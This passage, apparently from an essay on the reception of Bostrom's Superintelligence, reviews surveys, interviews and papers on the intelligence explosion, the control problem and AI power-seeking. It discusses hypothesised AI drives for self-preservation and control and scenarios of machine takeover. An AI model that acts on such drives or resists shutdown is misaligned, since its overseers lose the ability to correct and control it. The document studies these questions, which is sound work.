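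Both theses assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind. One traditional argument for this is that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the original drink and less money. A very capable machine would not let others exploit it like this, so on this argument its choices must fit a consistent set of goals. Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have each argued that avoiding exploitation does not require consistent goals. For example, a machine could keep its odd preferences and decline the last trade. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more practical argument. He expects developers to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful. The spread of AI agents supports his view, though an agent that works towards its user's goal for an afternoon is still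 far from having lasting aims of its own.

#### What "proportional" improvement requires

For the Singularity Hypothesis, Bales and colleagues draw on David Chalmers, whose 2010 paper states the argument more formally than Bostrom does. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is almost eleven times as capable as the original. If the first gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

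Bales and colleagues ask whether such percentages mean anything. The order in which runners finish a race shows who was faster, but not how many times faster. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked in the same way, nobody can say that one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, and the assumption cannot be stated. They suggest applying the argument instead to any ability that helps to increase itself, such as skill at training AI systems. The later takeoff models in effect do this.

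Overall, they judge that neither supporters nor critics of the Singularity Hypothesis have made a fully convincing case, and that the debates about goals are also unsettled. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, a more modest aim than proving it likely.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

Philosophers are a small part of the audience Bostrom wanted to reach. Surveys of AI researchers cover far more people, although the value of their opinions on this subject is debatable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, credit *Superintelligence* with a huge influence on elite opinion but argue that the main disagreements about the future of AI are about the history of technology rather than technical questions. One example is whether progress follows a long-term pattern that people can project forward. Computer scientists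 have no special authority on that, so the surveys are better evidence of how far the framing spread than of whether it is right.

#### The intelligence explosion

AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California, has run the only large surveys that repeatedly put Bostrom-style questions to AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, from autumn 2023, with 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Some of them read a short version of the intelligence explosion argument, which says that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Others estimated what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that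 can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The table gives the median answers. Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each round.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
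| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The answers hardly changed in seven years. Müller and Bostrom had also obtained a figure of 10 per cent for AI far above the human level within two years, though they asked a somewhat different question in 2012 and 2013. The typical researcher considered an intelligence explosion about as likely as not and a very fast one unlikely. Even a researcher who fully agreed with the argument would not necessarily accept Bostrom's fast takeoff, because he classes a change spread over several years as a moderate takeoff.

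#### Control and power-seeking

Researchers were more willing to accept the control problem. Grace and colleagues showed some of them Russell's version of it, in which an advanced machine gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at the time than those other problems.

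Respondents were less convinced of instrumental convergence. They rated how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. More than 80 per cent thought such systems were likely to find unexpected ways of achieving goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. Many researchers therefore seem to have accepted that machines will pursue goals in surprising ways, which is close to Bostrom's perverse instantiation, but doubted that this will lead them to seek power.

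Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or more. Such estimates are unreliable. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose participants might well have answered differently.

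#### Asking what worries people most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction, which they say leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 researchers who had recently published on AI, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question about what one thing worried respondents most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered it, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment or control. Deliberate malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

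O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, not as a potential superintelligence, which goes further than the answers support. Somebody who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist, so a low ranking for extinction is compatible with the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan's team also surveyed a broader group, including people who apply AI in other fields, and a quarter of respondents did not describe their jobs as mostly involving AI. Still, ten years after Bostrom wrote in his book that controlling superintelligence was the most important task of the age, very few AI researchers had been persuaded.

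#### Who knows the terms

Severin Field surveyed 111 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, on how well they knew the ideas, after inviting about 1,090 (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) The share who knew the term well or fairly well was 8 per cent for Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" and 47 per cent for the "alignment problem".

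Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the term for this idea. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks, and 35 per cent thought it would always be possible to turn off an AI that behaved badly.

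Field found that people who knew the terms were more worried, and he suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety professionally, and Field recruited most of them through a safety fellowship. He also had participants read a short text, in some cases a warning by Russell or Aschenbrenner, and their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but one would expect it to make some difference if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism.

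#### Interviews inside the companies

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The 11 who worked or had worked at a leading AI company were more inclined than the academics to expect explosive growth. All but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", although they disagreed about its timing and speed.

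They most often worried that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up in secret. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems increasingly to themselves. These worries are closer to the fear that some people will use AI to gain power over others than to the fear that a machine will take over by itself.

The 25 interviews show that Good's and Bostrom's terms had become ordinary speech among people who build these systems. So small a sample cannot show what researchers in general believe, and the selection favoured people who took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal contacts. Of the 182 people they invited, 157 did not take part.

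### The framing in peer-reviewed papers

Published papers are another measure of uptake. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two large databases of academic literature on 27 September 2024 for English-language work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and entries that only mentioned the subject briefly, and read the remaining 81 papers closely.

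Bareis and colleagues describe Bostrom as a key figure of reference in the papers they studied. Some of the papers describe AI passing from below the human level to superintelligence almost instantly, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff. Many put numbers on the danger, and these vary widely. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another that building AI from language models could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look precise. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss what AI would need to develop as predicted, such as chips, investment and political support. One exception is Thorstad's criticism of the growth assumptions.

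Many of the papers tie loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware. Bostrom's paperclip maker, by contrast, does not need to be conscious, and Bales and colleagues explicitly set consciousness aside. Some researchers who use Bostrom's terms are therefore making a different and weaker argument. Citation counts are a poor measure of acceptance for this reason, and also because critics such as Thorstad cite the book to reject it.

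The search favoured the framing. Anyone who writes about "existential risk" or "human extinction" is using FHI's vocabulary, and a paper on how to supervise a language model would turn up only if it used such words. The databases also leave out books, blog posts and reports, where much of the debate has taken place. The review is therefore informative about how academics argue about extinction, but it is weak evidence of how many AI researchers think in these terms.

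### Old arguments and new systems

By 2026 some prominent researchers were arguing that an intelligence explosion was possible. Chan and colleagues' September paper has 22 authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They call preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority and warn that it could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, a milder form of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

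Chan and colleagues base their case on what AI systems were doing by then. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. They also cite estimates of how fast AI research runs into diminishing returns. If these hold and nothing else gets in the way, fully automated research would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, especially on whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the process.

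None of this required having read *Superintelligence*, but FHI's influence on the paper is easy to see. The lead author works at GovAI, which began as FHI's governance team, and another author is Davidson of Forethought, where several former FHI researchers went. The paper may show that the institute's ideas outlived it, or that new systems led people to similar conclusions independently, and both are probably partly true.

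No survey can separate the two for the period after April 2024, when FHI closed. That would require asking comparable researchers the same questions before and after the closure, and finding out why their answers had changed. The AI Impacts results above stop in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their questions once, two months after the closure, and Field and colleagues interviewed each person once. Both reports came out in March 2026, but neither includes answers from that year. In any case, the closure was only a partial break, since the book stayed in circulation and most of FHI's researchers carried on elsewhere.

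OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and the date by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median answers about what would happen afterwards did not change. The results suggest that new systems changed when researchers expected such machines to arrive, but not how believable they found Bostrom's account of what would follow. However, the chatbots of 2023 gave researchers little reason to reconsider that account because they did little AI research, whereas the systems of 2026 do AI research and so give them more reason.

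The 2025 interviews suggest the same, since company researchers, who see the newest systems first, were more convinced than academics. But this difference could also arise because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work at these companies, or because employees gain from believing that their work is so important.

Bengio is the clearest individual case of a researcher changing his mind. In 2015 he knew the argument for superintelligence but suspected that AI research would stall. In 2026 he co-authored a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion was possible. His example suggests that evidence from real systems can persuade someone whom the argument alone did not. It would be more useful to know how many other researchers were persuaded this way, and a survey could ask them what changed their minds.
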